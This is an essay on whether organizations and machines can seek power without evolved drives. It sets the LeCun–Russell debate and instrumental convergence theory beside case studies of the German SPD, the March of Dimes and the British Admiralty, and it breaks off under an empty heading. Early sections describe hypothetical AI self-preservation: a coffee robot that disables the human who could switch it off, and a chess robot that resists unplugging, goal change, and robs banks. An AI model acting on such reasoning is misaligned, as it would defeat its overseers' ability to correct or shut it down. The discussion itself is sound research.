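# Organizations as power-seeking agents without evolved drives

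## Does wanting power require evolved drives?

Political parties, charities, government offices, churches and companies often try to grow, outlast their founders and gain influence over others. An organization here means a lasting group with roles, rules and a stated purpose, which continues as its members are replaced. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep money, members, territory, legal rights or influence beyond what the present task needs. When people or other animals seek power, a common explanation is an evolved drive, which is a motive produced by natural selection, such as the wish for status or dominance. That explanation does not apply directly to organizations, which have no bodies, hormones or ancestors. Finding the right explanation matters to researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence, because they disagree about whether a machine that never evolved would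 seek power.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 opinion piece for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that intelligence does not by itself produce an urge to dominate. They held that people confuse the two because they went together in the history of primates, where clever animals won rank and rank brought offspring. They described intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. As evidence, they cited other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, and female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence, and that AI systems, which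 never went through natural selection, had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered in the comments under LeCun's post, in a thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better for any p above zero, even though the calculation includes no hatred, ambition or fear of death.

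Zador objected that killing people is risky, since they or their own protective robots would hit back. Let q be the chance that pressing the button provokes a retaliation that stops the coffee. The robot then does better by pressing only if q is smaller than p, so Zador was disputing the numbers in Russell's argument and not its structure. LeCun wrote that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once the coffee arrives, and that engineers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards, much as a carmaker would be to leave out brakes. He added that goals an agent adopts only as means move it much less than hardwired ones do, and cited orangutans, which are clever but not social and show no wish to dominate. How strongly such goals move an agent is an empirical question that no toy problem can settle.

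### What instrumental convergence claims

Russell's robot is a small case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early version. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example is a chess robot, whose sole goal in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get money, which buys chess books and tutors, and to rob banks if nothing in its goal counts against robbery. It has a reason to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers as well, because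 then it would play less chess.

The usual wording of the thesis comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but no drive to do so. The distinction matters for organizations because a treasurer may have good reason to build up a reserve without craving one.

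Bostrom's argument also bears on LeCun's remark that the robot stops caring about survival once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom noted that an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking didn't use up anything it valued. That condition is hard to meet, because for most agents, and certainly for most organizations, further checking does use up something they value.

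The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the evolutionary objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argued that the case for expecting machines to seek power rests on the usefulness of power, not on the fact that humans seek it. Most people don't seem especially hungry for power because, he argued, behaviour depends on abilities and circumstances as well as goals. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He conceded that evolution was never an attempt to produce animals that don't seek power, and that engineers who try to build such machines might find it fairly easy.

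### How much follows from it

People who accept that power is useful still disagree about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

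Thorstad uses money to show that Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. An agent with several goals will not always sacrifice some of them to gain a useful means to the others. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Many people want a salary, but very few will do serious harm to others for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

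Those arguments include mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which show roughly that if one shuffles an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that the shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. This reply seems at least as good for organizations, because founders choose a purpose deliberately, often with limits attached, rather than at random.

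In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025), also a philosopher, tries to defend the part of the thesis he thinks is right. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and supposes that an observer knows only that an agent has goals and pursues them rationally. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If that set extends the other in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Similar reasoning favors survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get that lottery by doing nothing.

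Most real choices are messier because each option opens some possibilities and closes others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all. His proof works for three or more outcomes. In an example with four, position A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that counts three outcomes as good (worth 1) and one as bad (worth 0) expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that values only one outcome expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent it is.

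Absolute power avoids this difficulty, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would never do better in another position. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a crowded world like the present one, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for that much power and pursuing it is risky and means giving up other good things. Nearly all organizations operate in this crowded world. A patchy tendency to seek power among them would fit instrumental convergence about as well as a strong one, so the thesis is hard to refute from their behaviour. Their record can still be evidence about Goal Pursuit, but it is much weaker evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because so few organizations have ever had a chance at near-absolute power.

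### Why organizations are a test, and an impure one

In the 2019 argument, Russell counted profit-maximizing fossil fuel companies among the machines that people have built with the wrong objective, and LeCun answered that law already shapes the objectives of companies and governments. Slides from Self-Aware Systems (2014), Omohundro's company, list corporations and countries, along with animals and humans, as approximately rational systems to which the drives apply.

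Many organizations seem to seek power, although they have no genes or glands. They would therefore be counterexamples to the claim that a push for power can come only from natural selection acting on animals, if the push were their own. But people make an organization's decisions, and people have evolved drives. When a ministry fights for a larger budget, the minister's vanity may explain the whole fight.

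Members can also restrain an organization that would otherwise expand, because they bring scruples, friendships and a wish to go home in the evening. So whether an organization seeks power can't show whether wanting power requires evolved drives unless we know which of its traits come from its members. Carlsmith's check adds a further complication, because an organization may stay small simply because it would have to give up too much to grow.

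Organizations could come to seek power in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence. The most obvious is through the ambition of their members. A manager whose salary, staff and standing rise with the size of the department has private reasons to enlarge it, whatever the department is for. If members' ambition is the only source, power-seeking should disappear where growth brings members nothing. This explanation would also support Zador and LeCun, since organizations would only be passing on drives that evolution gave their members. Suitable test cases are hard to find, because growth can bring members prestige, job security and the company of colleagues as well as pay.

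Selection among organizations does not require ambition. It changes a population of organizations because some kinds grow or survive more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. If selection is at work, habits that favour growth should spread through the population. Evidence for this has to come from many organizations, since the history of one cannot show selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that natural selection does not depend on DNA, though they treat empires and human societies as marginal cases of it because these grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. They also warn against assuming that selection always favours the selfish. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek, and by the same logic donors, voters or regulators who decide which organizations last could favour modest ones. Power-seeking that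 arose through selection among organizations would require a kind of evolutionary process, but not an evolved psychology.

Reasoning in a role is the route closest to Russell's robot. An official asks what the organization's purpose requires, sees that more money, more members or a stronger legal position would help, and pursues them without personally wanting power and perhaps without gaining from it. Because this reasoning comes from the post and its purpose, power-seeking should persist even when an unambitious person replaces a domineering one. If it does, that is evidence against LeCun's view that instrumental goals motivate agents only weakly.

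An organization may keep pursuing growth after its officers change because the post gives each new officer the same private incentive. A change of officers can therefore distinguish the organization's own pursuit of growth from its officers' ambition only where the successors gain little from growth. Selection can make the two harder to distinguish, because organizations that pay their officers for growth may outgrow those that don't, and the private reward then spreads without anyone having chosen it for the population as a whole.

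## The German Social Democrats and the iron law of oligarchy

The members of the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) expected capitalism to collapse and meant to replace it with a society without class rule. The party was illegal from 1878 to 1890, yet by the count in Der Sozialdemokrat's *1,341,587 Social Democratic Voters*, a front page of March 1890, it had more voters than any other party. Its membership then grew quickly. The figures in Evening Post's *German Socialists* (1910) add up to about 587,000 members in 1908. Broué's *The German Revolution* gives more than 4.25 million votes for 1912 and 1,085,905 members for 1914.

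By then the party was also a large employer. Broué counts 90 daily papers, with 267 full-time journalists and 3,000 other staff, from manual workers to commercial directors. The party also ran insurance programs (Steenson, *Not One Man! Not One Penny!*). The economist Gustav Schmoller, quoted by the Bolshevik Zinoviev in *The Social Roots of Opportunism III* (1916), reported that one mutual aid society had 433 functionaries in 1902 and 2,948 in 1911, though some of these worked for trade unions.

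None of this brought the party into government. Nettl (1965) explains in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* that the chancellor of Imperial Germany governed regardless of who won elections, so a party could win members, money and seats but not office. Growth became the measure of success. Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, even argued that the isolated party's growth would throw the rest of society into such disorder that the party could take its place. Between 1906 and 1908 the leadership also extended its control to socialist youth groups that had formed independently, putting them under a committee on which the young socialists held four of the twelve seats.

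### Michels's chain of causes

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the party from 1902 to 1907 (*Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, Jacobin, 2024). He explained what had happened to it in a 1911 German book, which appeared in English as *Political Parties* (Michels, 1915). *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970) reprints the core of its argument.

Michels started from the size of the organization. Ten thousand members can't meet as often as a party's business requires, and in 1911 no speaker could have made himself heard by that many people, so they have to send delegates. In the early days members controlled these delegates closely. Some English unions chose them by rotation or by lot, and an Italian league of farm workers would not let its representative negotiate over wages until every member had signed a written authorization.

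Such methods fell out of use as the work became harder. A delegate who deals with tax, foreign policy and parliamentary procedure needs knowledge that choosing by lot can't ensure, and the more he learns, the less he has in common with members who work in factories. The party widened this gap by training its own officials at a school in Berlin, which opened in 1906. Of 141 students whose careers Michels reported, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it right after the course, and 40 went back to manual labor. He noted that students who failed to get a post tended to resent the party.

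Experts are hard to replace, and they can exploit this. Ferdinand Lassalle led one of the SPD's predecessors. When a colleague proposed a change to its rules in 1864, Lassalle threatened to resign, and it expelled the colleague. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after falling out with party members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three.

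Michels summarized his claim as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" (rule by a few), and it became famous as the iron law of oligarchy. The last step in his argument is that officials who make their living from a party grow cautious, because a bold policy puts at risk everything they have built, and the party ends up existing for its own sake. Later writers call this goal displacement.

### What would remain without ambition

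Michels argued that the main cause of oligarchy is a large party's need for leaders, which would remain even if the leaders had no wish to entrench themselves and the members were neither grateful nor passive. He called this need a matter of technical necessity and gave it more weight than the psychological changes that leaders undergo in office. A party whose members were all selfless would still need a treasurer, and a good one would still be hard to replace.

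The argument is convincing about oligarchy, but it does not explain the officials' caution. Selfless officials would be as free to call a dangerous strike as to avoid one, so something else must make them careful. For Michels it was mainly their new way of life. Workers who became officials rose into the lower middle class, and as Drochon summarizes the point in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, their loyalty passed from their old workmates to the party that paid them. This does not require a lust for power, but it does require people who need an income.

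Michels recorded another motive, although he did not treat it as a separate cause. Even the most radical socialists accepted the growing power of officials, because they saw organization as the only way to reach socialism and would rather give up some democracy than weaken the organization. An official could reason this way with no private stake, much as Russell's coffee robot protects itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

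### The vote for war credits

In August 1914 the party seemed to confirm Michels's argument strikingly. Its leaders had called for protests against war just before the fighting began. On 3 August its deputies in the Reichstag, the national parliament, decided by 78 to 14 to approve loans to pay for the war (Mühlhausen, 2015, *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*). The next day they voted for the loans unanimously.

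Michels wrote a chapter on the war for the 1915 English edition. He argued that a party which has become an end in itself can't resist a determined state, because it depends on that state for its existence. The Dutch Marxist Anton Pannekoek, whom Zinoviev quoted, wrote that if the party had called for mass action, the state could have confiscated its funds and arrested its leaders. Michels's chapter explains the vote after the fact, so it is not a successful prediction, though he had already argued before the war that organization makes parties conservative.

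Mühlhausen gives different reasons. The deputies believed the war against Tsarist Russia was defensive, their party had always supported national defense, and they hoped for the political recognition the state had long denied them. The first two reasons have nothing to do with protecting newspapers and salaries. The hope of recognition is a kind of power-seeking, but recognition could serve the party's voters as well as its officials.

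Later events are awkward for Michels's theory. Opposition to the loans among the deputies grew from 14 in August 1914 to 36 a year later and 44 in December 1915, when 66 were still in favor. These deputies depended on the party as much as before, so something other than their livelihood must have changed their minds. The party's two chairmen ended up on opposite sides, and in 1917 the party split. Kautsky joined the breakaway party, as did Eduard Bernstein, whose attack on Marxist orthodoxy Kautsky had spent years refuting. A leadership intent above all on preserving its organization should have avoided the split. A defender of Michels could reply that the majority held to its course, and that fear of suppression may have mattered most in the first days of the war.

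Officials' self-interest can also be used to explain opposite policies. Nettl argues that around 1903 the party's bureaucracy backed the orthodox Marxists because its own power depended on keeping the party isolated from the rest of society. In 1914 the same bureaucracy supported a policy that ended this isolation. We therefore need separate evidence that self-interest caused either policy.

The Bolsheviks also had a centralized body of professionals, and Lenin took the German party as his model, yet they did not become cautious. Broué follows the historian Carl Schorske, who thought the purposes and circumstances of the German bureaucracy's growth did more to make it conservative than its salaries did. The Bolsheviks worked illegally, had few opportunities to settle into Tsarist society, and had much less to lose. Paid officials alone, then, don't seem to make a party timid, but a large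 stock of legal property might, and even selfless officials would have reason to protect it.

### Weber's objections

Michels's mentor, the sociologist Max Weber, read an advance copy of the book and replied in a letter of December 1910, which Drochon discusses in detail. Weber denied that power is always conservative. The Jacobins had used power to revolutionary effect in France, and he thought the directors of the great industrial trusts had done the same.

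He also questioned whether the interests of leaders and members must conflict. Michels believed that workers were naturally revolutionary, so he saw the party's moderation as a betrayal. Drochon cites research suggesting that ordinary members wanted better living conditions more than revolution. If so, the officials who drifted towards reform were doing what the members wanted, and there was less goal displacement to explain. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it removes part of the evidence as well as part of the theory.

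Weber also argued that domination can be mutual. A shoemaker has power over his customer because he knows how to make boots, he wrote, but the customer also has power over him. Party members similarly have power over officials, who need their dues and votes.

Drochon adds that the famous slogan is stronger in English than in German, where Michels wrote that organization means a tendency towards oligarchy ("Tendenz zur Oligarchie"). The German wording allows for exceptions that a law would rule out.

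### Printers and wikis

One such exception is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties inside the union competed for its offices, which counts against the claim that members of a large organization can't get rid of their leaders. It counts less against the claim that a few people will lead, since Michels expected rival groups of leaders and, in the English edition, saw competition between parties as a partial remedy for oligarchy. A union with an opposition party can also still put its own survival first, because both parties may want it to survive.

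We can't learn from a single union how common the tendency is, so Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, studied wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. They started with the 76,473 wikis on a commercial host called Wikia and kept the one percent with the most contributors, which left 683 after they dropped those with corrupted data. They followed each wiki week by week up to April 2010, for a total of 146,858 observations.

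Shaw and Hill's measures center on administrators, who can delete pages and block other users. If Michels was right, a growing wiki should become less likely to appoint new administrators, the existing ones should do more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, and they should more often undo the work of experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill included the last measure as a sign that leaders' aims had diverged from those of other members.

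All three predictions held. When the number of contributors grew about 2.7-fold, the odds of adding an administrator in a given week fell by 19%, with the wiki's activity and existing number of administrators held constant. On the Seattle wiki, which Shaw and Hill use as an illustration, contributors kept arriving until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

The other two effects are tiny. Shaw and Hill write that 1% more contributors goes with 3% more policy editing by administrators and 5% more reversals, but their coefficients (0.025 and 0.045, with both variables in logarithms) imply about 0.03% and 0.05%. Doubling the number of contributors would go with increases of roughly 2% and 3%. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week.

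The result supports Michels's conclusion better than it supports his explanation. A wiki needs no meeting hall, and any number of people can easily be made administrators, so the technical need for leaders ought to be weak. Volunteers also have no salary to protect. The remaining explanations are the advantage of having arrived early, the skill that comes with practice, and the pleasure of being in charge, and the data can't distinguish between them. A reversed edit is also a doubtful sign of goal displacement, since an administrator may undo an experienced contributor's work because it is wrong.

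Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, had reached a more hopeful view. He traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. Both studies can be right, because Konieczny followed one policy on one very large site outside Shaw and Hill's sample, while they estimated an average and noted that some of their wikis were more democratic than others.

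### Ambition, selection or reasoning

Members' private interests clearly played some part in the SPD. The party offered workers an escape from manual labor, and some took its courses in the hope of a post. But even Zinoviev, who accused the leaders of treachery, conceded that many of them sincerely believed they were serving the workers. Members' scruples could also keep the party from gaining influence. In 1912 it became the largest party in the Reichstag, and one of its leaders, Philipp Scheidemann, briefly served as a vice-president. Nettl reports that the arrangement lapsed over such matters as wearing a frock coat and bowing to the emperor.

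The evidence for selection is thinner, because Michels drew mostly on one party. He did remark that the anarchists, who rejected fixed organization, had almost no political influence. If loosely organized movements tend to fade, the parties that last long enough to study will mostly be those with treasuries and paid officials, whatever their founders wanted.

Much of the record is consistent with leaders reasoning from the party's goal. On Kautsky's theory, the party's growth would lead to socialism, so an official who believed him had good reason to recruit members and avoid risks even if he cared nothing for power. Rosa Luxemburg, the leading radical in the party, thought this reasoning was mistaken. She argued that German trade unions had grown far more in response to persecution than in the years of tolerance that followed, and by 1910 she was asking what organizations were for if they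 existed only to grow. If she was right, the leaders damaged their cause by protecting the party. They could have done so out of self-interest or through an honest error about what the cause required, and the vote of August 1914 is consistent with both. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when an organization has achieved its purpose and that purpose no longer gives it a reason to survive.

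## What the American polio foundation did after the vaccine

In 1955 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis came close to achieving its purpose. Infantile paralysis is an old name for polio, a viral disease that can leave people unable to walk, as it had left President Franklin Roosevelt. He founded the charity in 1938 with his law partner, Basil O'Connor, who ran it for more than three decades. O'Connor raised money by asking a great many people for very small sums. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025), a history that draws on the foundation's archives, reports that more than 80,000 letters overwhelmed the White House mail after the entertainer Eddie Cantor asked people to send the president dimes. Cantor called the appeal the March of Dimes, which later became the charity's name.

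By the early 1950s the foundation had 3,100 local chapters, and volunteers did almost all of the chapters' work, according to David Rose of the March of Dimes archives. The foundation paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. About 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in a trial of the vaccine in 1954, and on 12 April 1955 researchers announced that it worked. New cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

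LeCun had said that Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to stay switched on once the coffee arrived. The foundation had similarly more or less achieved its goal, although people whom polio had already paralyzed still needed help. Yet in July 1958 O'Connor announced that it would also take on birth defects and juvenile arthritis. The foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support because of the broader mission, and recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects (Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*). In 2003 it began a campaign against premature birth, and in 2005 it added premature birth to its mission statement.

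The March of Dimes is still a sizable charity. For 2024, its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists 429 employees, an estimated one million volunteers, revenue of $83.6 million and expenses of $86.7 million. Salaries and benefits came to $42.7 million and grants to $5.7 million. This ratio doesn't show that the charity exists for its staff, because they do much of the charitable work themselves. In 2025 the charity supported more than 52,000 families with babies in intensive care, and its seven mobile clinics provided 5,095 medical visits, according to the March of Dimes' *Our 2025 Accomplishments*. Its walks and other events raised over $45 million that year.

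Premature birth has been a much harder target than polio. The 2003 campaign aimed to cut the rate by at least 15% by 2010, but the rate kept climbing, and in 2008 the foundation extended the campaign to 2020. In 2025 the rate was 10.41%, the same as in 2024, or nearly 380,000 babies (EconoTimes' *U.S. Preterm Birth Rate Holds at 10.41% as Racial Gaps Persist* (2026)). The foundation grades the country each year, and its latest grade was the fifth D+ in a row.

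### How means turn into ends

Sociologists already had a theory of organizations that outlive their reasons for existing. Robert Merton set out half of it in a 1940 essay, which he included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). Merton thought that a large office needs officials who behave predictably, so it teaches them to feel strongly about the rules. It makes this feeling stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load. The officials' loyalty then shifts from the office's aims to its procedures, and they follow a rule even when it defeats its own purpose. As a result, habits that usually make the office efficient cause it to fail in cases that nobody foresaw.

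Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials decided that going to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he went with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

Promotion by seniority and a pension at the end of a career strengthen the habit by rewarding officials who stay within the rules. But Merton thought it "too facile" to attribute all of their resistance to change to vested interests, because officials also take pride in their craft.

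Philip Selznick added to Merton's account in *An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy* (1943). Anyone who wants something that takes many people to do has to delegate, and the people who do the work then have problems of their own, such as filling posts, settling quarrels and finding next year's money. These problems have no necessary connection with the original purpose and may conflict with it. They are usually more urgent than the purpose, so they take up more and more of everyone's day. Eventually the members work mainly at maintaining the organization, although nobody has renounced its purpose. Merton and Selznick were both describing goal displacement, in which an organization's means become its ends.

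Once the polio foundation had its vaccine, its leaders kept the organization and looked for a new goal for it. Sociologists call this goal succession, in which an organization takes up a new goal when it has reached the old one or can no longer hope to. Neither Merton's account nor Selznick's fits the foundation very well. Merton's officials are rigid, and in O'Connor's place they would have kept following the polio procedures. Selznick's are too occupied with maintaining their organization to achieve its goals, whereas the foundation achieved its goal.

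### What the volunteers wanted

David Sills gave the best-known account of goal succession in *The Volunteers* (1957), a book that grew out of research for the foundation. In 1953, when news of promising vaccines leaked, O'Connor asked a staff member, Melvin Glasser, to think about what the foundation should do next. The leadership then commissioned a study from the founders of the Gallup poll and from Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, where Sills worked. The researchers surveyed the public and interviewed volunteers and local chapter leaders.

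Sills found that most volunteers had joined because somebody asked them to, and few had gone looking for a way to fight polio. Many valued the company and the feeling of doing something for their town. The end of polio gave these volunteers no reason to stop, since working on another disease would offer the same company and satisfaction. Sills also thought the foundation's structure would help, because the national headquarters had direct authority over the chapters and could turn them to a new task. He expected the foundation to find a new goal, and it announced one the year after his book came out. His prediction was not very risky, because the leaders had been planning the move for years and he was working on a study they had commissioned.

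His findings complicate the explanation based on members' ambition, because hardly any of the volunteers had a salary or a career at stake. They stood to lose companionship and a sense of being useful. These probably do rest on evolved motives, but not on a wish for dominance, the specific motive to which Zador and LeCun tied power-seeking. People who merely enjoyed working together could keep a national fundraising organization going without any of them wanting power.

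### Choosing a disease

Headquarters chose the new cause, not the volunteers. Dron found records showing that the staff weighed at least ten options, including arthritis, mental health, the common cold, the care of old people and juvenile delinquency. It is hard to think of a medical purpose that covers all of these, but each was a cause that a large fundraising charity might adopt.

The staff wanted a cause that would keep the volunteers and attract small gifts from every region and class. The Gallup and Columbia researchers advised them to put helping children ahead of training professionals and to offer hope through science. Glasser had written to O'Connor in 1954 that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", and that a new program needed some promise that research would solve the problem, even if only in the distant future.

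Congenital malformations met these conditions only after the foundation changed how it described them. Staff worried that talk of malformations would disgust people or frighten every expectant mother, so they presented the cause as having healthier children. The foundation's publicists popularized the milder term "birth defects", which covered everything from webbed toes to fatal brain malformations. A strong argument against the choice was that the foundation would have to turn away most of the affected children, including those with mental disabilities, because medicine could do little for them. This dismayed staff, but the foundation went ahead.

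The foundation was also unlikely to reach its new goal. Dron remarks that genes were harder to eliminate than germs, "which ensured long-term program viability." I doubt that anyone chose birth defects because the problem couldn't be solved. But charities that take on incurable problems don't run out of work, so selection among organizations could make such charities common even if no founder thought about it.

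### Two movements that did worse

If organizations simply did whatever kept them going, others that had lost their first purpose should have made the same move. The Townsend movement tried something like it. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, published a pension plan in a Long Beach newspaper. *The Townsend Plan Movement*, by the Social Security Administration, describes a swift and massive response that surprised him. He wanted the government to pay $150 a month, later $200, to every citizen who retired at 60 and promised to spend the money within 30 days, with a national sales tax covering the cost. His clubs claimed five million members at their peak, according to the encyclopedia entry *Townsend Clubs*, which attributes their decline to federal pensions and a quarrel over the 1936 presidential election.

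The sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied what remained of the Townsend movement in 1955. Its leaders had turned to selling vitamins and other products under the Townsend name, and its clubs had become places for older people to spend an evening together. The pension plan was still the official goal, but the main concern had become keeping the organization alive, an example of the displacement Selznick described. This did not save the movement, which had by then lost the great majority of its members.

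Social Security had not given the Townsendites what they asked for. The early benefits were small and went to few people, and the program overtook welfare payments for the elderly only after Congress amended it in 1950 (Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography*). Townsend was still arguing for his plan in 1943, and by the plan's own standards he had a point. His movement withered even though its goal was unmet, while the polio foundation recovered after meeting its goal. An organization's survival seems to depend less on having work left to do than on having something that donors or members want.

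The Woman's Christian Temperance Union is a harder case for the idea of a general survival drive. It had campaigned for total abstinence from alcohol since the 1870s, and it won national Prohibition in 1920 and lost it in 1933. Joseph Gusfield described the aftermath in *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (1955). The public now accepted drinking, and the Union could have settled for moderation or put its effort into other reforms, but it kept to total abstinence. Gusfield traced the occupations of its local leaders' husbands over several decades and found that well-to-do women had left the leadership and women from the lower middle and working classes had taken their place. The Union's tone also changed, from trying to rescue poor drinkers to condemning respectable ones.

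The polio foundation kept its supporters when it changed its goal. The temperance union instead kept opposing alcohol, and its supporters changed. A drive to survive could also explain the Union's choice, since a temperance society that accepted drinking may have lost its remaining members. But if a survival drive can explain both choices, neither is evidence of one unless we know how the leaders expected each choice to affect membership. Gusfield's account reads more like a description of women who sincerely opposed alcohol.

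### A survival drive or a sensible reuse

O'Connor's decision to keep the foundation going can be read much more charitably. He had thousands of chapters that knew how to collect money for sick children. Such a network takes years to build, and breaking it up while children still had other illnesses would have been wasteful. On this reading, polio was only the first part of a larger purpose, and the foundation continued because there were other diseases to fight.

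Some of the record supports this. The foundation stayed out of heart defects because other charities already worked on them, which an organization bent on expansion might not have done. By Rose's account, its 1998 campaign for folic acid, a vitamin that lowers the risk of certain birth defects, also helped to reduce those defects once the government required food companies to add it to grain. The attention that staff paid to donors is weak evidence of self-interest, because a charity needs donations to help anyone. Planners who cared only about helping people would have asked most of the same questions.

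Telling the sensible reading from the survival reading requires cases where what was best for the cause differed from what was best for the organization. Mental health may be one. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that, on the day of the vaccine announcement, O'Connor called it the country's greatest single problem and said that the foundation was considering it. She had urged him to take it up and did not know why he didn't. The sensible reading gains support if the staff dropped mental health because they could not raise enough to make progress on it, and the survival reading does if they thought the money would do more good there but feared that the volunteers would leave.

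Where the money came from would also be evidence. Reusing the network helped sick people only to the extent that it raised money they would not otherwise have received. Critics complained in 1958 that the foundation was competing with the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation for support from the same public. If gifts to other medical charities fell by about as much as gifts to the new program rose, the foundation had preserved itself and added little.

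The strongest evidence of the leaders' motives would be how they responded to offers that would have preserved the network of chapters but not the organization. If they only wanted to keep the network useful, they had a reason to keep the chapters together but no reason to insist on running them. The foundation did refuse to join the United Fund, which pooled the appeals of many charities, but O'Connor may have sincerely believed that a separate appeal raised more.

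From what Dron reports, I think the sensible reading explains why the foundation did something with its network, and the survival reading better explains which disease it picked. The options she lists for the foundation's future are all new causes, not closing. Closing would have done little harm to polio work, since there was less of it every year. Keeping the chapters when they were no longer needed to fight polio was power-seeking, though mild and friendly. The goal of beating polio can't have been the reason, because an agent with only that goal would have shut down.

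## The British Admiralty and the self-interest of officials

Unlike the polio foundation's volunteers, government officials usually have careers at stake in their organization's growth. The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson made the best-known case that officials enlarge their departments for private reasons. According to *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955), the British navy had 62 capital ships (its biggest warships) in commission in 1914, and 2,000 officials worked at the Admiralty, the department that ran it. By 1928 the navy had only 20 capital ships and almost a third fewer officers and men, but the Admiralty had 3,569 officials.

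The article is a satire first published in The Economist, but it describes a real mechanism. Parkinson imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, but he would lose his pension. He could share the work with an equal, but the equal would compete with him for the next promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D. He needs two because a single assistant would become almost his equal, while two keep each other in order. When C complains of overwork, he gets two assistants of his own, and D must then have two as well. Seven people now do what one did before. All seven are busy drafting, amending and passing round one another's papers, and A stays late to produce the letter he would have written alone.

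Parkinson drew two principles from this story: officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and officials make work for each other. The first is about rank, so it is close to the dominance motive that Zador and LeCun traced to primate history. The second needs no ambition, because seven selfless officials would also send each other drafts. It explains why a large office stays busy, but not how it became large.

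Parkinson went on to claim that a department's staff grows in peacetime by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year, regardless of changes in its workload. His formula adds a number of hours to a number of years, so he can't have meant it seriously. Readers have still often taken the Admiralty figures seriously. In *Many more Admirals than ships*, the former cabinet minister John Redwood (2026) calls Parkinson's work a great satire but also a documentary, and repeats the figures as fact.

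### What happened to the Admiralty's staff

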